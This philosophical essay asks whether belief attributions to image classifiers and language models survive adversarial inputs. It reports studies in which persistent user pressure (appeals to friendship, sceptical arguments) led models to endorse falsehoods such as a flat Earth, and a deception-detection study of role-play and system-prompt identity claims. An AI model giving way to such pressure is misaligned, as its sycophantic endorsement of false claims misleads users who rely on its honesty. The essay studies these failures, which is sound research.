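Independence deals with the circularity. A domain's description can mention causes of failure, as the condition about cells near the flasher does, but not failure itself. We can therefore limit the domain to "pictures without heavy fog", even though we chose that limit because fog causes mistakes, but not to "pictures that are clear enough for the classifier".

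The length of a domain's description has to include whatever someone needs in order to apply it. Dennett explained why in a footnote about his six frames of dots. Sending the letter "F" seems like a very short way to send someone frame F, but it works only if the recipient already knows what "F" stands for, and a system with a name for every possible frame would need some names as long as the frames themselves. Similarly, someone could use the word "clean" for exactly the pictures that a classifier gets right. The word is short, but its definition might be a list of millions of pictures.

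Such a list certainly exists, but that may not be enough. Dennett was willing to grant a similar point about beliefs, that some unimaginably long list of physical conditions would predict everything a belief predicts. But he thought this was uninteresting, because a list of the same kind could replace "is a herbivore", and the pattern biologists describe with that term is still real.

The length of a domain's description also depends partly on vocabulary. The philosopher David Lewis thought that addition was a more natural thing to mean than quaddition, which is "worse by a disjunction" because it does one thing for small numbers and another for large ones. By the same reasoning, "photographs" is a better domain than "photographs, except those taken on a Tuesday". But a language could have a single word for the second, just as it could have a word for "grue". Boghossian also doubted that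 one notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. The choice of language matters less when a description is long, because a dictionary for translating between two languages has a fixed length. Most descriptions of domains are so short that the dictionary could be longer.

The third condition is that the description should also hold for inputs in the domain that nobody had tested when the domain was chosen. Kowalenko compares claims about dispositions to fitting a curve to data points. A curve with enough bends can pass through every point and still miss the next one badly. Narrowing *D* after each failure is like adding bends. The description will never have failed on the current *D*, but that gives us no reason to expect it to succeed on new inputs. It is reasonable to revise *D* once we understand a failure, as long as we then test the description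 on new inputs from the revised domain.

The last condition differs from the others because a description can fail it and still be true. Suppose a classifier is reliable on pictures from one camera in constant light. This domain is independent, simple and easy to test, but if nobody uses the camera, the description has no use. If a domain leaves out the dangerous situations, the description may pick out a real pattern that we would be foolish to rely on.

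Newton's mechanics at low speeds meets all four conditions, since most things people build move slowly. Our descriptions of each other's beliefs and goals also meet them fairly well. We expect people to know what is in front of them when they are awake, sober and looking at it, and we can check all three without asking whether the person is right.

### Four candidates

The table applies the conditions to four possible domains for an image classifier.

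| Domain | Independent of success? | Cheap to state and apply? | Predicts new cases? | Covers what people care about? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training distribution | Yes | Yes for a source of pictures, but not for a single picture | Yes, as an error rate | Partly |
| The normal environment | Depends on what "normal" means | Usually | Yes, until the environment changes | Mostly |
| All inputs not chosen by an opponent | Yes, if we go by the opponent's aim | Short, but we cannot apply it by looking | Yes, as an error rate | Not where opponents are common |
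| All inputs that look ordinary to people | Yes | Yes | No, because of tiny perturbations | Yes |

The training distribution, which is the source of the training pictures (such as photographs people upload), does not set a boundary for the domain. It is an obvious choice because training gives us a reason to expect success there, but it only determines how likely different inputs are. The altered panda could turn up among uploaded photographs by chance, though the probability is minute. We can therefore say that the classifier labels about 95% of pictures from this source correctly, but not whether any particular picture belongs to the domain.

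This domain is also too narrow and fragile for most users. They want to classify pictures from new cameras and in new file formats, and these changes can cause many extra errors. KataGo, by contrast, trained mostly on games against itself but also plays superbly against people. If we ascribed beliefs to it only in positions from self-play, we would leave out much of the success that led us to ascribe beliefs to it.

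The description could instead be limited to the normal environment, but "normal" has several meanings. If it means "usual", the domain is another distribution, made up of the pictures users actually have instead of the training pictures. If it means the conditions that explain why the system works as it does, then the normal environment for magnetic bacteria is the Earth's magnetic field, and a bar magnet falls outside it. If it means the conditions in which the system works properly, the definition is circular.

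Normal environments can also contain opponents. Many of the messages a spam filter receives come from people trying to get past it, and a vending machine's owner expects some customers to try fake coins. So this domain might exclude the altered panda photo in someone's holiday album, but it does not exclude attacks on systems that normally deal with opponents.

We could restrict the description to inputs that no opponent has chosen. We would have to define an opponent as anyone who is *trying* to make the system fail, so that the restriction doesn't depend on whether the attempt works. The restricted description then predicts new cases quite well, because random changes rarely fool a classifier. Some strange failures remain, since a language model can respond oddly to a glitch token that nobody chose maliciously.

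However, an attacker could deliberately make a picture that could also, in principle, come from a faulty camera. The picture would be outside the domain if it came from the attacker and inside it if it came from the camera, although the classifier would receive the same numbers and give the same answer. This is consistent if the domain is defined by where pictures come from, but someone who has only the picture cannot tell whether to trust the description.

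Excluding inputs chosen by an opponent doesn't work for Go, because an opponent chooses every other stone. Excluding only opponents who look for the program's weaknesses instead of good moves is also hard to justify, because strong human players study their opponents' weaknesses too, and the expert who learned to beat KataGo with rings was playing legal Go to win.

The last candidate avoids all these problems. We can decide whether a picture looks ordinary by showing it to people, without knowing where it came from or what the classifier would answer, and the domain includes nearly everything that people want to classify. It also works fairly well for other kinds of adversarial input. It could exclude a huge ring on a Go board and "SolidGoldMagikarp" in a sentence, because people would find both unusual.

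Limiting the description to ordinary-looking pictures fails for tiny perturbations because the altered panda looks as ordinary as the original. The domain therefore includes every invisible change an attacker could make to a photograph. A few exceptions would not matter much, but without leaving the domain, an attacker can find one next to almost every photograph that an ordinary classifier gets right.

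To say that these pictures are only a tiny share of the ones that look ordinary, we have to weight each picture, and the criterion "looks ordinary" does not determine the weights. If we weight pictures by how often they turn up, we are using a distribution again. If we require the description to hold for *every* ordinary-looking picture, we are requiring the classifier to resist every attack that people cannot see. Ordinary networks fail that test, so the domain of ordinary-looking pictures would suit only a highly robust classifier, which has less need of a restriction.

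For an ordinary classifier, the most defensible restriction specifies a source of pictures and an error rate, such as "photographs that people upload, with about 5% noise". This is modest because it does not identify which pictures will be exceptions. For the same reason, nobody can use it to excuse an individual mistake afterwards by claiming that the picture was outside the domain.

### Whether a belief has to survive a challenge

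Someone could accept that it is useful to restrict the description to some inputs and still deny that the classifier has beliefs, on the grounds that a belief has to be stable. If we believe that a picture shows a panda, we go on believing it when the light changes or a little dust falls on the picture. If the classifier's "belief" can vanish while the evidence for it remains in the picture, perhaps it was only a tendency to answer correctly under favorable conditions.

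On Dennett's view of belief, "it has this belief on *D*" can mean that ascribing the belief helps us predict what the system does on inputs in *D*. This does sound odd, because the classifier's weights are the same for both panda pictures. If it knows what pandas look like when it processes the first, it presumably still knows when it processes the second. But we often ascribe abilities in this way. Someone can know their way around a town by day and get lost there at night, without losing any knowledge at dusk.

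Dennett did expect beliefs to have some stability. In *True Believers*, he imagined a contest between a person and a Martian who can calculate the movements of every particle. Both observe a woman on the telephone with someone who will pick up some wine and come home with the boss within the hour. The person predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating a huge number of details, including how the car slows down at a junction and so avoids a collision. Many of these details could have been different without changing the outcome. Dennett wrote that patterns of belief and desire persist by "absorbing physical perturbations and variations that might as well be considered random".

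Image classifiers have this kind of stability, since random changes to the pixels rarely affect their answers. The objector wants stability against deliberately chosen changes, which is much harder to achieve.

Dennett's discussion of thermostats gives the objector more support. A simple thermostat would work just as well connected to a water tank, so it is hard to claim that its states are about heat. Dennett imagined giving it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. As it gains connections to the world, it becomes more sensitive to a change of environment and better able to adjust to one. It also becomes more natural to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. An image classifier has only one connection to the world. It cannot look at the panda from another angle or ask who sent the file, so it has few ways to detect that something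 is wrong.

But people's beliefs can also fail under a challenge from someone with the right equipment. Dennett describes an experiment in which John Grimes showed people colour photographs for ten seconds each, told them a picture might change, and asked them to press a button if they saw this happen. Using an eye tracker, a computer changed the picture while their eyes were jumping from one point to another. When Grimes swapped the heads of two cowboys on a bench, most people did not press the button. When a bright blue crater lake turned black, half of them missed it.

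Rensink, O'Regan and Clark got a similar result without tracking anyone's eyes. They alternated two versions of a picture, with a brief black screen between them. In one example, an engine on a large aeroplane appeared in only one version. People who knew that something was changing often needed 20 to 50 alternations to find the change, and some had not found it after 30 seconds.

We would still say that these people had beliefs about the cowboys and the aeroplane. We would add that people can normally see such changes, but not when the changes happen during an eye movement or behind a blank screen. This is a good domain restriction because it is short, it is defined by eye movements and screens rather than by mistakes, and it predicts that people will miss other changes made in the same way.

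The comparison is slightly too generous to the classifier. The participants failed to notice a large change, while the classifier responds to one that is almost too small to measure. The participants also kept nearly all their other beliefs, including that they were looking at a picture of two cowboys. The classifier only labels images, so when an attacker changes its label from "panda" to "gibbon", it has no other answers about the image that stay the same.

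Even so, the experiments show that perfect stability is too much to ask. Dennett took this view of a similar requirement, Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint. Roughly, this requires a thinker to be able to recombine ideas freely, so that anyone who can think that lions roar and that penguins swim can also think that lions swim. Richard described believers who seem to break this rule. Dennett answered that generality is an ideal that all believers approximate but none reach, and that under strict definitions of belief, no ordinary person would count as a believer. He compared this to asking how well a radio has to work to count as a genuine FM tuner, and whether it would still count if it received only one station.

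Stability is probably an ideal of the same kind. If so, a belief that covers only some inputs can still be a belief, but the objector is right that the size of the restriction matters. Grimes had to track people's eyes and change a picture in the middle of an eye movement to push them outside their domain. An attacker with a copy of an ordinary classifier can do the same to it by adding a faint pattern to almost any photograph. If the classifier is a believer at all, it is a very limited one, rather like the radio with one station.

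A restricted description also doesn't require us to say that the classifier believes the altered panda is a gibbon. Dennett took a similar attitude to Kripke's fictional Pierre. As a boy in France, Pierre hears that "Londres" is pretty. He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English there and decides that London is not pretty, without realizing that it is the same city. Philosophers have written hundreds of pages about whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. Dennett thought that we know exactly what state of mind Pierre is in, and that the trouble comes only from trying to write it down as a list of beliefs. Similarly, we could know everything the network does with the altered panda and still have no good answer to what it believes.

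## How far belief attributions to language models hold across inputs

An image classifier only labels pictures, so there is little to check its supposed beliefs against. A language model can answer a question about pandas, write a story about them, bet on what they eat and correct someone else's mistake. We can use all of these behaviours to test the claim that it believes pandas eat bamboo. Philosophers and AI researchers already ascribe beliefs to language models, and many accept that these ascriptions fail on some inputs.

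### Quasi-beliefs and a consistent core

David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ascribes "quasi-beliefs" to language models. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. Philosophers who side with Dennett define belief itself this way. Chalmers doesn't claim that this definition captures real belief, because most philosophers think real belief requires more. He admits that it makes quasi-beliefs "cheap". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a map, which we can interpret as believing that the flat has a certain shape and wanting to cover all of it.

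Chalmers argues that a core of consistent behaviour is enough to ascribe many quasi-beliefs to language models, despite their inconsistencies. He accepts that a model will be too inconsistent to have any quasi-beliefs in some domains, so he restricts the attributions by domain, though fairly loosely.

Critics worry that if we rely on a core of contexts where a belief attribution holds, we will overlook the failures outside it. If a friend believes a shop is closed, we expect her to say so, stay away and be surprised if she finds it open. A model may do some of these things in one context and not in another, while sounding equally fluent in both. People used to the core will therefore rely on the model in contexts where the attribution no longer holds. Describing what the model does in each kind of context separately would avoid this, but the description would be long and would not help us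 predict how it will act in a new context. Still, the critics are right that we can admit there are gaps without knowing where they are.

### Testing for the same belief in different places

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed a stricter standard in 2024. According to Friedman and Duede's summary in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026), a representation inside a model counts as a belief only if it is usually accurate, fits with the model's other representations, helps produce the output, and occurs across different domains. The last condition, uniformity, is hard to reconcile with a belief that covers only some inputs.

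Researchers trained an early probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate true statements from false ones. They used only affirmative statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann showed that the probe failed on negated ones, so it had not found a general representation of truth. Later researchers found representations that generalize better, though one team concluded that models represent truth along two directions, one of which depends on whether the sentence is negative.

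A restricted belief can still meet a weaker version of this condition. We can sensibly limit a belief to certain situations, just as we say that people see well in daylight, but not to certain sentences about the same fact. A system that accepts "Paris is in France" but has no settled response to "Paris is not in France" hardly believes either sentence.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether models have internal representations and whether they have robust dispositions to act. They argue that models satisfy the main philosophical theories of representation, but in an earlier version of the paper they left open whether models have the dispositions. A model might represent a bridge as unsafe and still advise someone to cross it when the question is reworded. On Dennett's view, the dispositions matter more, because they are what an interpreter has to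 predict.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested such dispositions directly. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have kidney disease, games in which one player is secretly a werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. For each case they asked for 16 different responses, some of them probability estimates and others decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet.

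If a model has a degree of belief about a case, that one number should explain all 16 responses. Smolin and Wilder called the number *z* and assumed that, for each yes-or-no decision *j*,

log-odds of "yes" = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ × log-odds of *z*

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). Each question has its own *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ, which stay the same for every case, and *b*ⱼ must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without restrictions like these, any behaviour would pass the test, since a single number can in principle encode any behaviour.

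Smolin and Wilder then inferred *z* from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much worse for weak models. For the most capable models, they also stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula in two domains and applied it to the third. This is a real pattern in Dennett's sense, because one number per case and a short list of constants capture much of the information in 16 separate responses.

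The models also faced the same decision worded as a bet. A bet that gains two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when the event's probability is above a third. A model should therefore treat it like an instruction to say "yes" above 33%. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was worded as a bet, while the strongest model's threshold hardly changed.

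So the beliefs of capable models seem fairly uniform, but this is an average-case result, like a classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs. The researchers wrote the questions in advance, and nobody searched for wording that would break the pattern.

Friedman and Duede raise a different doubt, that models may merely *accept* what they appear to believe. During a trial, a lawyer can accept that her client is innocent, and reason and act accordingly, without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay mostly the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. Alternatively, a model's beliefs may be fragmented, so that each context brings out a different one. Probes are too coarse to distinguish these possibilities, so researchers have to vary the stakes and the evidence and observe what the model does.

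Friedman and Duede compare this to research on electric fish, which locate things in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Scientists had studied the fish's brains by applying signals to the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realized that prey produces much narrower signals. By applying those, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as the natural habitat. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it retains. This habitat includes adversarial prompts, because some people try to get around the models' safeguards.

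### Arguing a model out of basic facts

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) had an opponent argue against language models' apparent core beliefs. They define a core belief as one that so many other beliefs depend on that people usually keep it even when they can't answer an argument against it. They chose five candidates: the Earth is round, evolution is true, the Apollo landings happened, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 4.

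Each conversation began with a false statement, such as "Barcelona is the capital of Spain". After the model corrected it, the researchers applied up to 20 rounds of pressure, which came in four kinds.

| Pressure | What the researchers argued |
|---|---|
| Relational | Friends trust each other, so the model should trust the user over its training data |
| Epistemic | The model repeats patterns from data that it cannot check, so it does not really know anything |
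| Concession exploitation | The model has already admitted some uncertainty, and must apply it to this claim too |
| Meta-argumentative | The model's replies are a predictable series of evasions |

None of this is evidence about Spain or the shape of the Earth. The researchers counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgment. They did not count answers that the model marked as hypothetical or disclaimers about certainty from a model that still affirmed the fact.

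They first tested eight models available in October 2025: GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and DeepSeek's Chat and Reasoner models. All eight came to accept false claims, typically within three to eight turns, and relational pressure was enough to make each of them do so. Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner accepted Barcelona as the capital of Spain after the user appealed to friendship. GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat and described a sun that circles above it like a lamp.

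In February 2026 the researchers tested eight successors: GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, preview versions of Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, and newer versions of the two DeepSeek models. Some of these withstood the appeals to friendship. They pointed out what was wrong with the user's demand and held their position when the wording changed or the user threatened to end the conversation. The researchers still got each of them to give way. The models conceded that their confidence was only a product of training, applied that concession to ordinary facts, and finally withdrew the fact in question. The most resistant gave way only after the user described their habits of argument to them.

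The experiment does not show how often this happens, because the researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it did so in any run. A model that yielded once is counted the same as one that yielded every time. The researchers' summary also groups endorsing a falsehood with suspending judgment, which is a much milder failure. Students in philosophy seminars sometimes say that they can't really know the Earth is round, but they still act as though it is.

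Sokol and colleagues also did not test people, or compare the five facts with trivial ones that a model might give up even sooner. They conclude only that the models did not always protect these commitments, and their evidence supports this well. They also suggest that for current models it is "argument all the way down", with no beliefs that stay fixed when the arguments run out. To support that claim, we would need to know whether a model that has just agreed that the Earth is flat would also plan a flight differently.

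### Pretending, and being told

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, met the same problem when they looked for clear examples of AI systems deceiving people, which they needed to test methods of detecting deception. To label an example as deception, they had to know what the model believed. They adopted Dennett's definition of belief and noted that it works well in everyday use. For example, a programmer may notice that a model *thinks* the project uses one software tool when it uses another, and fix the problem by saying so in the prompt. But they concluded that models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals.

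In one test, the model was instructed to play a secret service agent who knew of an incident at a secure facility under the White House. When the President asked whether the documents there were safe, Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, and described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. The scenario's benchmark would score this answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues thought the model was more likely writing fiction. When the researchers told models in such scenarios that they could stop role-playing, the models almost always went back to their real identity.

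The same request to stop had much less effect when the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, simply stated that Gemini was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen, and changed its answer only after long questioning and convincing evidence, or something close to a trick. When the prompt was "Pretend you are Qwen", the request worked. Smith and colleagues inferred that the plain statement had changed what Gemini believed about itself, while the instruction to pretend had started a game.

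They considered whether Gemini was just obeying its instructions, and rejected this because "pretend" is an instruction too. The argument is good but not decisive, since an obedient system might take "You are Qwen" as an order to keep up the identity and "pretend" as permission to drop it. Either way, the difference makes sense in intentional terms. "You are Qwen" is like what doctors tell a patient who wakes up without any memories, who will believe what they say about who he is. "Pretend" is like a script, which an actor performs without believing it.

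Congdon objects that a model's quasi-beliefs seem to reverse at once when we tell it to act as a villain, and doubts that anything so easy to reverse is a psychological state. But an actor can say lines that contradict their beliefs without changing those beliefs, and the model may be doing the same. We need some independent sign that the model is acting, such as how it responds when asked to stop. Otherwise we could excuse every contradiction as a performance.

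Some attributed beliefs are also harder to change than others. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites experiments in which Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in models through further training. Many implanted facts behaved much like genuine knowledge, but those that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained brittle. So the facts that much else depends on seem somewhat resistant to retraining, even if a persistent user can talk a model out of them.

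Smith and colleagues give two further reasons why it is hard to identify a model's beliefs. First, we can usually guess an animal's goal (food, safety, a mate) and infer its belief from what it does, but with a model we are often unsure of both. Second, in a pure conversation a model's statements are its only actions, so we can't check them against anything else it does. GPT-4o may have said that the Earth is flat because it had come to believe this or because it wanted to please the user, and the transcript is consistent with both explanations. Models that use tools and carry out tasks should give better evidence.

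### Reasons and meaningless strings

Sokol and colleagues used only pressures that a person would recognize as reasons or threats. People do defer to friends, get lost in sceptical arguments and give in to keep a conversation going. We can therefore keep the intentional stance and revise the goals we attribute to the model, supposing that it cares more about agreeing than about being right. We would then expect a model that gives way to friendship about Barcelona to give way about evolution too, and relational pressure did work on both subjects.

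Other inputs change a model's response without offering any reason for the change. Researchers have found strings of characters that do this despite meaning nothing to a human reader. Glitch tokens, which rarely appeared in the model's training data, can have a similar effect by accident. When asked to repeat a username, a version of GPT-3 answered "distribute", and no plausible belief or goal would make that answer rational. To predict it, we would have to know about the model's vocabulary and training, or have seen it happen before.

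We can often tell the two kinds of input apart by rewording them. An appeal to friendship works through its meaning, so it should work about as well in other words. The glitch token "fortawesome" misled a model until a program split it into ordinary tokens that spelled the same thing, so its effect cannot have come from its meaning. The test is not perfect, since equivalent bets did not have the same effect on the weaker models that Smolin and Wilder studied, and wording sways people's choices too.

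We can recognize something as a reason without finding it a good one. Hardly any adult would give up 2 + 2 = 4 for a friendship. By Stich's standard, which measures others against ourselves, giving it up for that reason is much stranger than making a mistake in giving change. We can still treat the model as a believer, but only if we assume it is much less rational than it seems on other occasions.

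Sokol and colleagues report that the same route to surrender worked across models and runs. Someone who has learned that route no longer needs to ask what the model would find persuasive. Like Dennett's asylum attendant, they have moved to a kind of design stance. The input consists of reasons, but they use it because it has worked before.

### The character as the believer

The same model can play a helpful assistant in one conversation and a villain in another at the same time, so perhaps we should attribute beliefs to the character or the conversation rather than to the model. A different context would then involve a different believer, and a contradiction between two contexts would be no more puzzling than a disagreement between two people.

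Chalmers locates the quasi-beliefs in a thread, a series of computing steps, each of which receives the conversation so far. Different machines and different models can carry out the steps. In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin object that earlier proposals paid too little attention to how models adopt a persona to suit the context. They add two candidates, one tying a persona to the whole model and the other tying it to one running conversation.

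Keeling and Street (2026) use Dennett's idea of real patterns to defend the view that characters can have minds. They argue against Jonathan Birch, who regards characters as projections by the user, partly because several models in different places may produce a single conversation. Dennett probably would not have seen the use of several models as a problem, since he counted his second set of frames as bar codes even though they had no clean original.

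Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times, and then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Yet answers that followed one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict those that followed another. This is some evidence that what we call a model's belief belongs partly to its weights, which all its conversations share, and partly to the particular conversation.

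Treating the character as the believer handles role-play well, because what the model says while playing a villain no longer counts against the assistant's beliefs. We can then restrict attributions about the assistant to conversations in which nobody has asked the model to be someone else. We can check whether a conversation qualifies without knowing whether the model's answers are right, which is a requirement for an acceptable domain.

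The reply explains the experiment on core beliefs less well, because each reversal happened within a single conversation. On the thread view, the same believer first defended the round Earth and then gave it up. A defender could say that a new character appeared at that point. GPT-4o's case gives this a little support, since the model's tone also changed and it invited the user to "walk together on this shared ground". But treating a changed answer alone as the sign of a new character repeats the mistake of narrowing a domain after every failure, because no character could then ever change its mind and no description of one could fail.

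A character that lasts for only one reply also gives an interpreter little more to predict than Dennett's lectern does. Someone who relies on the assistant's beliefs also needs to know whether the assistant will still be there after the next message, which they cannot infer from those beliefs. Glitch tokens remain a problem on any version of the view. We could invent a character who believes that "distribute" is how to repeat a username, but that would not help us predict how the model will respond to the next glitch token.
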